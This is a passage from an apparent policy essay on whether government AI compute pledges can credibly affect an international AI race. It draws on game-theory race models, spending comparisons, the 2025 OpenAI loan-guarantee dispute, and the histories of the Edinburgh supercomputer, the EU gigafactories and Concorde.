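But none of this shows that ordinary compute pledges have the same effect. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, and say that the United States can pursue a general lead in technology without such a race. That is in tension with Rendall and colleagues' point about counting. Both can be partly right, because foreign analysts can see a large data centre and estimate its power supply without knowing what its owners run on it. A pledge for a few university machines should worry nobody, but if a government pledged enough compute to train the most capable models, a rival would not know how it would be used.

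### Racing when everyone shares the disaster

One might expect the prospect of catastrophe to make both sides more careful. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it may have no such effect once a race is under way. Two states are each able to deploy a very powerful AI system. Whoever deploys first pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe, and the leader receives a prize V. Otherwise a disaster costs both states D. If the winner takes everything, the two payoffs are

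leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D.

The disaster term is the same on both lines, so it drops out when a state compares leading with following. A state deploys once πV is greater than I, however large D is. But deploying has a positive expected payoff only when πV is greater than I + (1 − π)D. In the range between these two thresholds, which Tan calls the "suicide region", each state deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so.

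If I = 10, π = 0.9 and D = 200, a state will deploy once the prize is worth about 11, even though it expects to gain from deploying only if the prize is worth more than about 33. With a prize of 20, the leader expects to lose 12 and the follower 20, so each state would rather lead. Doubling D to 400 leaves the prize at which a state will deploy at about 11, but raises the prize it needs to break even to about 56. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that does not strike first can expect to survive, so a worse war makes it more reluctant to strike.

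A state that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has a further reason to hurry. If it thinks its own system would be safe with probability 0.9 and its rival's with probability 0.8, it expects to lose 40 by following and at most 30 by leading, so it would deploy even if the system were worth nothing.

Tan does not model public subsidies, but the formulas suggest how they would matter. If the state pays half of a lab's cost of 10, the lab will deploy once the prize is worth about 5.6 instead of 11. The country still pays the full 10 and needs a prize of 33, so the range of prizes at which the lab deploys against the country's interest widens. The subsidy has this effect only if the lab expects to receive it, so a credible pledge is more dangerous here than an empty one.

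D cancels only if we assume that waiting does nothing to reduce the chance of disaster. This assumption is reasonable if the rival is certain to deploy at the same moment with the same safety measures. If the rival might stop too, waiting could prevent the disaster altogether, and D no longer cancels.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that improve their technology until each decides to stop for good. A company's profits rise as its own technology improves and fall as its rival's does. Advancing the frontier also brings a growing risk of a disaster that permanently wipes out both companies' profits. A company that assumes its rival will stay where it is continues as long as the percentage growth in its profits would exceed the chance of disaster, for example if another year would raise profits by 5% and bring a 3% chance of disaster. When companies see each other's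 decisions immediately, neither goes beyond the point where the two are equal.

This restraint can fail when a company learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped. If the delay is long enough, each may race forever, because the first to stop would fall behind for too long before the rival followed. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each company suspects the other might be one that never stops. In a setting where both would already prefer to stop together, they always race until disaster strikes if the suspicion is strong enough. With moderate suspicion they may stop at once or race until disaster, and with very little they almost certainly avoid racing forever.

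Fudenberg and Koh write about companies but note that their model may also apply to the United States and China. A government that committed to ten years of expansion with no provision for stopping would look to its rival much like the type in the model that never stops. Breaking ground on schedule would then make the race more likely. Publishing construction and spending figures could reduce this risk by letting a rival see quickly if the programme stopped, although Fudenberg and Koh find that somewhat faster news can also tempt each company to wait for the other to stop first.

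### Where the argument is weak

In Spencer and Brander's game, country A's subsidy leads company A to add 1.6 units of R&D and company B to cut 0.4, so b is −0.25 and total R&D rises from 14.8 to 16. Spencer and Brander show that if company B responded by increasing its R&D, country A would do better to tax its company's R&D than to subsidise it. In this theory, a government that expects foreign labs to match its support therefore has no reason to offer it. The two governments' subsidies, rather than company B's response, intensify the race, and total R&D rises further, to 17.1, once country B subsidises too.

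Even that reply is not an escalation in the example, because each government pays 2.53 per unit of R&D when both subsidise, slightly less than the 2.67 that A pays alone. In *Revisiting Strategic Protectionism in Network Markets*, Hashimzade and Sun (2026) find that one government's R&D subsidy does encourage the other to subsidise more, in a model where a product becomes more valuable as more people use it. But when this network effect is strong and the two products are not close substitutes, subsidies can leave both countries better off than no intervention. Such a race might be worth having if its costs are only economic, but the model includes no risk of accidents.

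The gain that tempts governments to subsidise is also small. In the example, country A spends 24 of public money to move from 146 to 148. Spencer and Brander warn that taxes have a cost of their own, and at the rate used in the earlier data centre example, no R&D subsidy is worth offering here. Governments may still subsidise for jobs, for prestige or out of fear, and then the theory no longer predicts how a rival will respond.

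The military version of the argument faces a different objection, that fear of disaster may give states a selfish reason to stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose either to race to superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or to pause and make it fully safe. If the harm from a catastrophe is large enough compared with the prize, each state prefers to pause whatever the other does. If the harm is somewhat smaller, each prefers to pause only if the other does, and if it is smaller still, both race.

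Roussel and colleagues reach a different answer from Tan because in their model a state can reduce the risk by pausing. If it still wins, it wins safely. In Tan's model the rival deploys anyway, so pausing leaves the chance of disaster unchanged. Much therefore depends on how certain each state is that the other will go ahead, and a believable promise to keep building makes the rival more certain. A promise to buy compute is still weaker than a promise to deploy whatever the risk, since a government can use a data centre for safety tests.

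Roussel and colleagues also find that racing is most likely when the two states are nearly level, because cutting corners is then most likely to decide who wins. A pledge by the leading state may widen the gap, and in some cases that state then prefers to pause while the other still races. A pledge by the trailing state brings the two closer to level, where both have the most reason to race. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions for a mutual pause look limited at present, but argue that growing concern about losing control of AI is widening the range of conditions in which one could happen.

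## The case that public pledges are too small to change the race

A pledge can deter or provoke a rival only if the rival has reason to notice it. Frontier labs may have little reason to, because private companies pay for nearly all of their compute and spend far more than public programmes do. On this view, a pledge changes who has access to compute, for instance by giving a university its first large machine, but not how fast the most capable models improve. In the notation used earlier, D is so small that b hardly matters. The argument draws on company forecasts, a study of data-centre costs and the remarks of officials who trust the market to replace a failed lab, though no one behind these sources makes the whole argument.

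### The size of the gap

Governments usually announce a total for several years, while companies forecast their capital spending (on buildings and equipment) one year at a time, so the table converts both to dollars a year. Britain's £2 billion covers about five years, as does the ₹10,372 crore (about $1.25 billion) that India's cabinet approved for the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024. The table also uses five years for the European gigafactories and the Genesis Mission, an American programme that applies AI to scientific research, but that is an assumption.

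*DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) reported more than $5 billion in federal commitments. The figure for the private contribution to Genesis comes from *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (Wilkinson, 2026). Fitzgerald collected the company forecasts at the end of October for *Follow the CAPEX* (2026).

| Spender | Announced | Public money a year | Private money a year |
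|---|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactories | €10bn public, €20bn private | $2.3bn | $4.6bn, hoped for |
| US Genesis Mission | over $5bn public, $2.4bn private | $1.0bn | $0.5bn, in tools and credits |
| UK compute roadmap | up to £2bn public | $0.5bn | – |
| IndiaAI Mission | ₹10,372 crore public | $0.25bn | – |
| Amazon | 2026 forecast | – | $220bn |
| Google | 2026 forecast | – | $195–205bn |
| Microsoft | 2026 forecast | – | $170bn |
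| Meta | 2026 forecast | – | $135–145bn |
| Four companies together | 2026 forecast | – | $720–740bn |

The four programmes offer about $4 billion of public money a year, about as much as the four companies spend in two days. Even if Washington spent all of its Genesis money in one year, the 11 companies did the same, and Europe received all the private money it hopes for, the total would be about 2% of what the four companies plan to spend. The European figure is generous, since by Stan's count only about €1 billion of the gigafactory money was committed.

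The comparison is inexact because the companies' spending includes warehouses and ordinary cloud services, and Genesis pays for research projects as well as machines. But even if half of the companies' spending had nothing to do with AI, the public programmes would still equal only about 1% of the rest. The table leaves out China, so the comparison is weak evidence about a race in which the Chinese state competes.

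The companies' forecasts also change by more than the programmes are worth. Their combined forecast rose by roughly $80 billion between January and October 2026, about twenty years' worth of the public money in the table. In the autumn, Microsoft cut its own forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity, and that cut was more than the four programmes together provide in a year.

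In the Genesis Mission, some of the support goes from the labs to the government. Wilkinson lists Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that labs train on, as the largest contributor at $1 billion, and OpenAI as giving $200 million. A lab seems unlikely to change its plans because of a programme it helps to pay for.

### Time matters more than money

If public money is so small beside private money, governments might do better not to spend it on compute. In *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that governments should not spend scarce public funds on a lucrative industry, whether through energy subsidies, tax cuts or other outlays. They recommend that governments instead remove what slows projects down, such as permitting backlogs, queues for grid connections and shortages of electrical equipment.

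The case rests on a financial model of a 100-megawatt data centre run for twelve years in each of ten countries. In the United States, such a site is worth roughly $10 billion over its life. A one-year delay costs its owner about $550 million, largely because the chips could have earned nearly $200 million a month when new. Doubling the price of electricity costs $441 million, and losing the usual state tax incentives costs $338 million. Chips and servers make up most of the bill and cost about the same everywhere, so cheap land or labour changes little, and subsidies have to be very large to matter.

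Building times therefore largely determine which countries are attractive. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate about 22 months from approval to running chips in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. In their ranking, adding a year to the building time in the United States would drop it from second to fifth, and cutting a year from India's would lift it from fifth to second.

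They also compare OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, with the European Commission's gigafactories. In June 2025, Abilene received its first Nvidia chips, and the Commission received 76 non-binding expressions of interest in the gigafactories. By December, Abilene was running an estimated 100,000 chips. A year later, nobody had begun building a gigafactory.

The model relies mostly on public data, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues call its conclusions tentative. It is more a prediction of where companies will build than of how much they will build in total. The researchers want the build-out to shift towards democracies, not to speed up overall, so their evidence bears mainly on the race between states.

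Yet their figures also weaken the argument that governments are too small to matter. If the cost of delay grows in proportion to a campus's size, a permit that lets a one-gigawatt campus open a year earlier is worth about $5.5 billion to its owner. That is more than the four programmes in the table spend in a year, and the permit costs the treasury almost nothing.

Power works in a similar way. In June 2026 the Trump administration offered $17.5 billion in loans for ten nuclear reactors to supply data centres (Associated Press, quoted in *Trump Gives $17.5 Billion in Loans for 10 Nuclear Reactors*, 2026). In July it finalised a $3.26 billion loan for about 100 transmission projects in Texas (Patteson, *Trump finalizes $3 billion loan to upgrade Texas grid*, 2026). Together, the loans are about as large as the full multi-year public totals of the four compute programmes. Borrowers have to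 repay them, so they cost taxpayers much less than grants would. The reactors will come too late for any data centre now under construction, but the Texas lines could affect how soon a lab can switch on its chips.

### The dispute over a backstop for OpenAI

A government can also support a lab by guaranteeing its loans. OpenAI came close to asking for such a guarantee in 2025 but backed down within a day because of the backlash.

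OpenAI had already asked for help in less contentious terms. In March 2025 it recommended tax credits, loans and "other vehicles" for companies building AI infrastructure. On 27 October it wrote to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI calls for CHIPS Act tax credit to be extended* (2025), it wanted the 35% tax credit for chip factories to cover AI data centres and server makers too. It also proposed grants, loans and loan guarantees for suppliers of the materials and grid equipment.

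On 5 November Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the government could provide a "backstop", or guarantee, for the financing. Asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she replied, "Exactly." She said a guarantee "can really drop the cost of the financing" and let a company borrow more against the same assets, as Quartz reported in *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*.

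Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank will lend a company 60 towards a data centre that costs 100, at 10% interest. If the Treasury guaranteed the loan, the bank might lend 85 at 5%. The company would then pay 4.25 a year in interest instead of 6, and put in 15 of its own money instead of 40. The 40 it would have spent on one data centre could cover its share of more than two and a half.

Friar wrote that evening that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had "muddied the point". The next day David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout. He wrote that America had at least five major frontier companies and that "if one fails, others will take its place". But CNBC's *Trump AI czar Sacks says 'no federal bailout for AI'* (2025) reports that he also wanted to make permits and power generation easier to obtain. Phillips-Robins and colleagues later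 rated this kind of help above subsidies.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also denied wanting guarantees for its data centres, although he said the company had discussed them for chip factories. "If we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail," he wrote (Reuters, *OpenAI discussed government loan guarantees for chip plants, not data centers*, 2025). He thought it might make sense for governments to build and own AI infrastructure, provided they also kept the gains. A day later, anonymous officials told Bloomberg that the idea was not being considered (*Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar*, 2025).

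In a letter to Sacks and Kratsios, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren suggested that OpenAI might be deliberately entangling itself with the government and the economy so that Washington would have to rescue it. She asked whether officials had planned any explicit or implicit backstop. In a second letter, this time to Altman, Warren (2026) wrote that Sacks had not replied by late January. She also pointed out that Altman had declined guarantees for OpenAI's data centres but had not rejected loans and guarantees for the industry, from which OpenAI would gain a great deal. OpenAI had committed to spend about $1.4 trillion over eight years, or $175 billion a year, and expected to make losses until 2030.

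Her distinction has held up fairly well. The measures and proposals that followed in 2026 brought the government closer to the industry, but none was a federal guarantee of OpenAI's debt.

In July OpenAI considered giving the government 5% of the company, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Floats Giving Government 5% Share in Company* (2026). A government that owned such a stake would have a further reason to prevent OpenAI from failing. Later that month, *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) described a private version of the backstop, for a ten-gigawatt campus in Ohio. The $250bn is about twelve times the full public totals of the four programmes in the table, which supports the argument from size. But if Nvidia gave the guarantee, a failure at OpenAI would also damage Nvidia, which supplies OpenAI's competitors.

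Over the summer the Securities and Exchange Commission exempted some data-centre debt from rules on packaging and reselling loans. In November the Senate passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which would write many of the industry's preferred energy policies into law, and sent it to the House. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026), in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, call the bill a covert bailout. They borrow the term from the law professor Cheryl Block, who distinguished open rescues, such as cash and credit guarantees, from help through looser rules, lower taxes or protection from competitors. The term is a stretch, because the bill would help healthy companies as much as failing ones. But their account shows how much a government can help the industry without breaking a promise to withhold cash.

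The same month, President Trump intervened to restore Jensen Huang as Nvidia's chief executive, and the company's shares soared. Common Dreams' *‘Too Big to Fail’?* (2026) reports that critics saw this as the first government bailout of the AI industry. Restoring a chief executive is much less than paying a company's debts, but it makes a promise to leave AI companies to the market harder to believe.

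### Why a promise not to rescue is hard to keep

Sacks's statement was also a promise, and it suffers from time inconsistency. Once a company is about to collapse, the government is tempted to pay too much, just as it is tempted to build dams once people have built houses on Kydland and Prescott's flood plain.

Suppose a company can build a modest campus that costs 100 and reliably earns 110, or a large one that costs 200 and earns 280 if demand is strong or 80 if it is weak. Strong and weak demand are equally likely, so the large campus earns 180 on average, a loss of 20. Without a rescue, the company builds the modest campus and gains 10.

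Now suppose the company builds the large campus with borrowed money, and demand turns out to be weak. It cannot repay 120 of what it owes, and its collapse would cost suppliers, power companies and the lenders' other customers a further 100. A rescue moves 120 from taxpayers to the lenders, and at the rate used earlier the extra taxes cost the economy 24. The government would rather the economy lose 24 than 100, so it pays for the rescue, whatever it said beforehand.

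A company that foresees this expects to gain 40 from the large campus, since it keeps the profit in good times and taxpayers cover the loss in bad times. The expected loss to the country as a whole is 32. The large campus becomes the company's better choice once it puts the chance of a rescue above one in two. Its lenders make a similar calculation and charge less interest, so the expected rescue works much like the guarantee that Friar described, except that nobody signs it and it appears in no budget.

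This reasoning depends on how much damage a collapse would do. If the harm to others were below 24, the government would let the company fail, and its promise to do so would be believable. Sacks's remark about five frontier companies implies that the harm is small. Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, similarly argues that nothing in technology is too big to fail and that failure is a normal part of Silicon Valley.

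That may be right about a single lab that makes bad decisions, but it is less convincing if demand for AI disappoints everyone at once, because the other four companies would then be in trouble too. The harm also grows as companies borrow more, so each new loan makes the promise less believable and gives the next lender less reason to worry. Warren cites a Financial Times estimate that OpenAI's partners had borrowed almost $100 billion to build data centres for it.

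Political opposition, however, could make a rescue less likely. Warren and Senator Bernie Sanders oppose one from the left. From the right, Horowitz (2026) warns in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem* that Washington is drifting back towards the bank bailouts of 2008. A president who expected to be punished by both sides might let a lab fail even if a rescue looked cheaper.

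The hope of a rescue could affect the race more than any compute pledge. If it made OpenAI's commitments only 5% bigger, it would add nearly $9 billion a year, about twice the public money in the table. Nobody has measured this effect, and it probably matters much less to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, which can pay for most of their building from profits. It matters most to companies that depend on borrowing, including some frontier labs.

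### Countries without a frontier lab

The comparison with American companies can also mislead in countries that have little compute of their own, where a modest pledge can be large relative to what already exists. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the European Union's share of the world's most powerful AI computing at less than 5%, and they know of no large AI cluster operating in Australia, Italy or South Korea. The EU's seven gigafactories, each with at least 100,000 advanced chips, would more than double the computing power of its present network of 19 AI data centres, according to McNeil.

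A European company that hopes to train its own models, such as Mistral in Paris, may have good reason to care whether the Commission delivers the gigafactories it has pledged, and so may neighbouring governments competing to host the same site. OpenAI has much less reason to care, because when the Commission invited bids in July 2026, the planned minimum for one gigafactory was about the number of chips that OpenAI's Abilene site was already running in December 2025.

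## Whether governments can bind themselves to long compute programmes

A company such as Mistral has to judge the Commission's pledge by the funding and contracts behind it, because the same headline figure can appear in a minister's speech or a signed contract. British ministers, for example, announced a supercomputer in Edinburgh, dropped it and restored it in just over two years, and the parties still disagree about whether the first promise was funded.

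### The Edinburgh supercomputer, 2023 to 2026

In the March 2023 Budget Jeremy Hunt, then chancellor, announced about £900 million for a network of AI computers and an "exascale" supercomputer, which can perform a billion billion calculations a second. In October the government named Edinburgh as the preferred site. UKRI (UK Research and Innovation), the public body that distributes most government research money, planned to install the first part in 2025. But in its press release, *Preferred location for new supercomputer announced*, UKRI made delivery "subject to full business case approval", so officials could still refuse.

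The university already had somewhere to put the machine. According to Edinburgh Innovations' *Edinburgh to lead new era of UK supercomputing*, it had built a £31 million wing under the City Region Deal, a regional investment agreement. In its autumn newsletter, EPCC (2026) dates the computer room from the same deal to December 2020, so the university seems to have committed most of the money well before the government promised it a machine.

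Labour won the July 2024 election, and on 2 August the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) dropped the £800 million supercomputer along with £500 million for AI computing. John Womersley, a special adviser at the University of Edinburgh, told Times Higher Education that people there "knew this wasn't nailed down" but had thought it would probably go ahead. Data Center Dynamics reported that the university's principal, Sir Peter Mathieson, lobbied ministers to reverse the decision.

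Ten months later, in June 2025, the new chancellor, Rachel Reeves, confirmed up to £750 million for what Computer Weekly's *UK government recommits to Edinburgh supercomputer plan with £750m funding pledge* called "a very similar initiative". The size of the machine was still undecided, and the government's announcement, *Scotland to host UK’s national supercomputer as Chancellor confirms £750 million investment*, left DSIT and UKRI to make sure it was good value for money.

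The restored project is going ahead, but late, and has so far outlasted the government that restored it. UKRI's *Next National Supercomputing Service* (2025), a notice to suppliers, gives a budget of £300 million to £330 million for the machine itself, less than half of the headline figure. The rest presumably pays for the building, electricity and staff. UKRI expected to invite bids in February 2026 but did so at the end of July. EPCC expects a winner in early 2027 and a working service in the first quarter of 2028. Builders broke ground in June 2026 and had finished the steel frame by September, according to EPCC's *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026).

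### Why the first promise failed

Temptation, elections and events can each lead a government to break a promise. Temptation explains little here, because in August 2024 there was no finished machine that the government could use without paying for it.

Events explain a bit more, since Reeves had just claimed that the previous government had left a £22 billion hole in the public finances. But nothing had happened to make a supercomputer less useful, and the same ministers restored the project at nearly the same price within a year.

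The election mattered because the new ministers inherited a project they said was unfunded, not because they disliked it. Peter Kyle, the science secretary, told a House of Lords committee that he had not cut the programme because it "did not exist in the first place". According to Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024), he described a £1.3 billion shortfall in his department's budget and said he could cut other programmes, ask the Treasury for money it did not have, or carry on "as though the programme was happening". In May 2025 he told the Commons that the Treasury had not sent his department a single letter about the money, and that his predecessors had made only "verbal commitments" (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2025).

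The Conservatives disagree. Andrew Griffith, their science spokesman, replied in a September 2024 debate that UKRI was paying for the machine from its budget of nearly £9 billion a year. He added that the previous science secretary had confirmed the project in writing to UKRI's chief executive (Parallel Parliament, *All 1 Debates between Dawn Butler and Andrew Griffith*, 2024). Public Finance's *Treasury cancels £1bn AI investment* also reports that the 2023 Budget allocated £800 million. In a written answer two weeks after the debate, a minister accepted that the Budget announced the project but said "no new funding was allocated for it" (Parallel Parliament, *ICT*, 2024).

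Both accounts can be true if ministers told UKRI to build the machine but gave it no extra money. Spread over five years, £800 million is a little under 2% of UKRI's income. UKRI could have found that, but only by cutting other research, and somebody would have had to choose which. Dropping the machine instead would have embarrassed a minister who had announced it, but it was much easier for the new ministers, who could blame their predecessors.

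I therefore think the election led to the reversal because the promise had never got beyond an announcement and a letter. A supplier contract signed before July 2024 would have forced the new government to weigh the saving against paying compensation. Paying the university faster would not have helped much.

### Where other pledges stand

The table compares six programmes on the same questions. The Japanese, Korean and Chinese entries describe the position in late 2025 unless a later date appears.

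| Programme | Announced | In law or contract | Spent or chosen | Slipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh supercomputer | £800m in 2023, up to £750m in 2025 | Multi-year budget and a building contract, but no supplier yet | Steel frame complete | First installation planned for 2025, service now due in early 2028 |
| EU gigafactories | €20bn facility in 2025, €10bn of public money in 2026 | Regulation of January 2026, with €1bn in the current EU budget | No site chosen | Call about six months late, and bidding deadlines extended |
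| US Genesis Mission | Over $5bn | Executive order and annual appropriations | 278 projects chosen | Nothing obvious after one year |
| Japan's chip and AI framework | At least ¥10tn by fiscal 2030 | 2025 law letting the state buy shares in chipmakers, and annual budgets | About ¥1.7tn approved for Rapidus | Rapidus still aimed to start mass production in 2027 |
| South Korea's AI computing centre | Up to ₩2.5tn | No contract after the first two tenders | One bid, in October 2025 | Two tenders without a bidder |
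| China's third Big Fund | ¥344bn | Company with state shareholders | Shareholders pay in over several years | No fixed building timetable |

The European gigafactories have a firmer legal basis than Edinburgh had in 2023, but most of their funding is still only planned. In February 2025, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced a €20 billion facility for up to five sites, according to Commersant. By the July 2026 call, the €20 billion had become the amount Brussels hopes private investors will add to €10 billion of public money.

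The EU should provide half of the €10 billion and member states the other half. The EU's half would consist of up to €500 million for each of four projects and up to €1 billion for each of three larger ones (european.cloud, 2026). According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), €4 billion of the EU's €5 billion depends on the budget that starts in 2028, which governments are still negotiating.

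The law limits the EU's contribution to 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and member states must at least match that contribution. At 17%, €5 billion supports about €29 billion of equipment, close to the advertised total of €30 billion. The €1 billion already committed supports just under €6 billion. The Commission puts the cost of a gigafactory at €4–5 billion or more, so the €1 billion would cover the EU's share of one or two complete sites, or the first stage of several.

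The EU and member states promise to spend this money on computing time for at least five years once a site is running, while the companies finance construction themselves. This is close to the earlier example in which a government promises a company 40 on completion and then has every reason not to pay. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) guards against this by requiring a hosting agreement for each site and giving the EU's Court of Justice jurisdiction over disputes about it. A company that holds such an agreement can sue, but no company holds one yet.

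The Commission planned to invite bids for AI gigafactories in early 2026 but did so on 30 July, with a deadline of 12 November. In October it moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids was probably less serious than it sounds, since few bidders submit three weeks early. In November the EU's supercomputing body gave bidders for one of the two lots until 4 February 2027. At the end of the month, El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) reported another extension, to 30 December, presumably for the other lot.

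EuroHPC JU extended the call to February because member states needed time to finish their budget procedures and submit their financial commitments, according to its notice, *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). This is more worrying than the missing bids. The regulation requires each member state to commit its share before the call opens, so that bidders know the money exists, which is a sensible commitment device. Eighteen countries had signed a joint agreement by the opening, as Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* reported, but some governments had evidently still not met the requirement three months later.

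The American Genesis Mission rests on an executive order that President Trump signed in November 2025. A later president could revoke the order without Congress, and the programme's money depends on what Congress votes each year. Its protection is mostly political. Burt counts more than 340 members in its consortium, including 157 companies and 142 universities, and many of them would complain to their representatives if the funding stopped. Spreading money widely makes a programme harder to cancel, but probably also makes it worse at building one very large machine.

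Japan's government promised in November 2024 to spend at least ¥10 trillion (about $65 billion) on chips and AI by fiscal 2030. A 2025 law lets the state buy shares in advanced chipmakers, but parliament still approves the money in instalments. The largest beneficiary is Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 to make the most advanced chips in Hokkaido. Rapidus estimated that it needed about ¥5 trillion to reach mass production, and the ¥1.7 trillion approved by late 2025 was about a third of that. If the state stopped there, it would lose nearly everything it had spent, so further payments are likely. The commitment may therefore hold, but in a way that is bad for taxpayers, because Rapidus knows the state is unlikely to stop paying.

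South Korea's government planned to build a national AI computing centre through a joint company with private partners, but nobody bid in the first tender, which closed in May 2025, or in a second round two weeks later. The public side would have held 51% of the shares and could have required its partners to buy them back. The centre also had to move towards Korean-made AI chips. Companies were therefore being asked to commit money to a business that the state controlled and could leave at their expense.

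The government then cut its planned stake to below 30% and dropped the buyback and the chip requirement. In October 2025, a group led by Samsung SDS, the Samsung group's computer services company, made the only bid. The Korean case suggests that a state can make its promise more believable by giving up control, but that it then loses much of the leverage over labs that makes public compute attractive to people worried about a race.

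China's third "Big Fund", which invests in chip companies, began in May 2024 with registered capital of ¥344 billion (about $47 billion) from the finance ministry, state banks and other public investors. It is planned to last 15 years, longer than any of the pledges above. China has no competitive elections that could bring in a government with other plans, but that removes only one of the three causes of reversal. A company that loses its support has little hope of suing the state. In 2022 anti-corruption investigators detained several people who had run the earlier funds, and managers may well have seen that as a change in the rules.

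### From a speech to a treaty

The table lists the devices in these cases by what a government has to do to escape them, roughly from easiest to hardest.

| Device | What a government must do to break it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Explain itself | Edinburgh in 2023 |
| Strategy paper | Publish another one | The UK Compute Roadmap |
| Multi-year budget | Change the figure in the next budget | Edinburgh since June 2025 |
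| Appropriation | Repeal the law or withhold the money | The Genesis Mission's annual funding |
| Signed contract | Pay compensation | The building work in Edinburgh |
| Independent body with its own money | Change the body's rules and recover the money | China's Big Fund, in part |
| Treaty | Break international law and face another state | Concorde |

How easily a government can undo a spending commitment varies by country. Britain's government can rewrite a multi-year budget at its next spending review. The EU's long-term budget needs the agreement of every member state, which makes the €1 billion already in it hard to remove but does not protect the €4 billion outside it. In the United States, appropriations are law, but in 2025 Congress rescinded about $9 billion it had already approved, mainly for foreign aid.

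An independent body's ability to sustain a programme depends on having its own money. UKRI was independent enough to run the Edinburgh project and had written instructions, but it relied on ministers for its income, and the project was dropped when they changed. China's Big Fund has its own capital, though the state appoints the people in charge. A contract with a large cancellation penalty would probably bind a government more tightly than either arrangement. Much depends on the break clause, since a department that can cancel on 90 days' notice for a small fee has hardly bound itself.

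A treaty adds another government that wants the promise kept and can afford to go to court. Kyle's budget is a small example. In November 2024, three months after dropping the supercomputer, he confirmed that he had ring-fenced the money for Horizon Europe, the EU research programme that Britain had rejoined by international agreement. There were other reasons to protect Horizon, which pays for research in nearly every British university. Still, no other government had a stake in the supercomputer.

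### Concorde, or what it costs to hold

On 29 November 1962 Britain and France signed a treaty to develop a supersonic airliner and share the cost and work equally. The treaty had no withdrawal clause. By most accounts British ministers wanted none because they feared the French would pull out.

Labour took office in October 1964, blamed its predecessors for the state of the economy and wanted to cancel Concorde. France refused. Harold Wilson, the prime minister, later wrote that his legal advisers expected France to win at the International Court of Justice. The court would probably have made Britain pay half of the development cost anyway, which officials put at about £190 million. In January 1965 the cabinet decided to continue.

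The Concorde treaty held because leaving would have cost Britain as much as staying, and Britain would get an aeroplane only if it stayed. Britain's likely bill for leaving also rose in proportion to the project's costs, so no overrun could make withdrawal worthwhile. Biologists later used the name "Concorde fallacy" for the mistake of continuing just because one has already spent a lot, but in 1965, at least, the ministers had a better reason to continue.

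Officials in 1962 expected Concorde's development to cost £150 million to £170 million, but by the mid-1970s the British and French governments had spent more than £1 billion. Inflation accounts for only part of the increase. Other airlines gave up their options, and only 14 aircraft entered service, all with the two countries' national airlines, which flew them until 2003. A government that could have left cheaply would probably have done so by the early 1970s, when the market had largely disappeared.

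The Concorde treaty also pushed the cuts on to other projects. In the first months of 1965 Wilson's government cancelled three British military aircraft, including the TSR-2 bomber, which had already flown. No other state had a treaty right to any of them. The comparison is imperfect, because Britain hoped to buy American aircraft instead, and no American airliner could yet replace Concorde. But a binding commitment doesn't add money to the budget, so if a government binds itself to one supercomputer, the next budget crisis will bring deeper cuts to the research grants of the people who were going to use it.

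### A promise to buy again

AI chips lose most of their competitive value within a few years, so a ten-year compute pledge includes a promise to replace them at least once. Existing and planned commitments are much shorter. UKRI's notice for the Edinburgh machine gives an estimated term of five years, to August 2031, with a possible extension to 2033. The EU's purchase guarantee lasts at least five years. DSIT's planned £250 million contract for commercial cloud computing runs for less than three.

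If a government spends 100 on chips today and promises another 100 in five years, the assumptions in Britain's AI plan imply that the second purchase will buy eight times as much computation, while the compute used for the largest models will rise 1,024 times. Relative to the frontier, the new machine would be 1/128 as large as the old one was when new. To keep its place, the government would have to spend 12,800 instead of 100. Growth at that speed may well not last, but a pledge in pounds does not fix the amount of compute or a country's position in a race.

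Each replacement also gives the government another chance to quit the programme. If a government is 80% likely to buy the next machine each time, a programme that needs two replacements has a 64% chance of reaching the end. The odds are worse when the old machine wears out before the new one is ready, because users go elsewhere and fewer people remain to lobby for the programme.

UKRI closed ARCHER2, the national supercomputer in Edinburgh, in November 2026, more than 12 months before its replacement is due. Mark Parsons, EPCC's director, wrote in the centre's newsletter that the decision was inexplicable. DSIT's roadmap had promised to prevent this kind of gap in service. Nobody broke a contract, and the £750 million for the new machine is still available, but British researchers face a year without the service they depended on.

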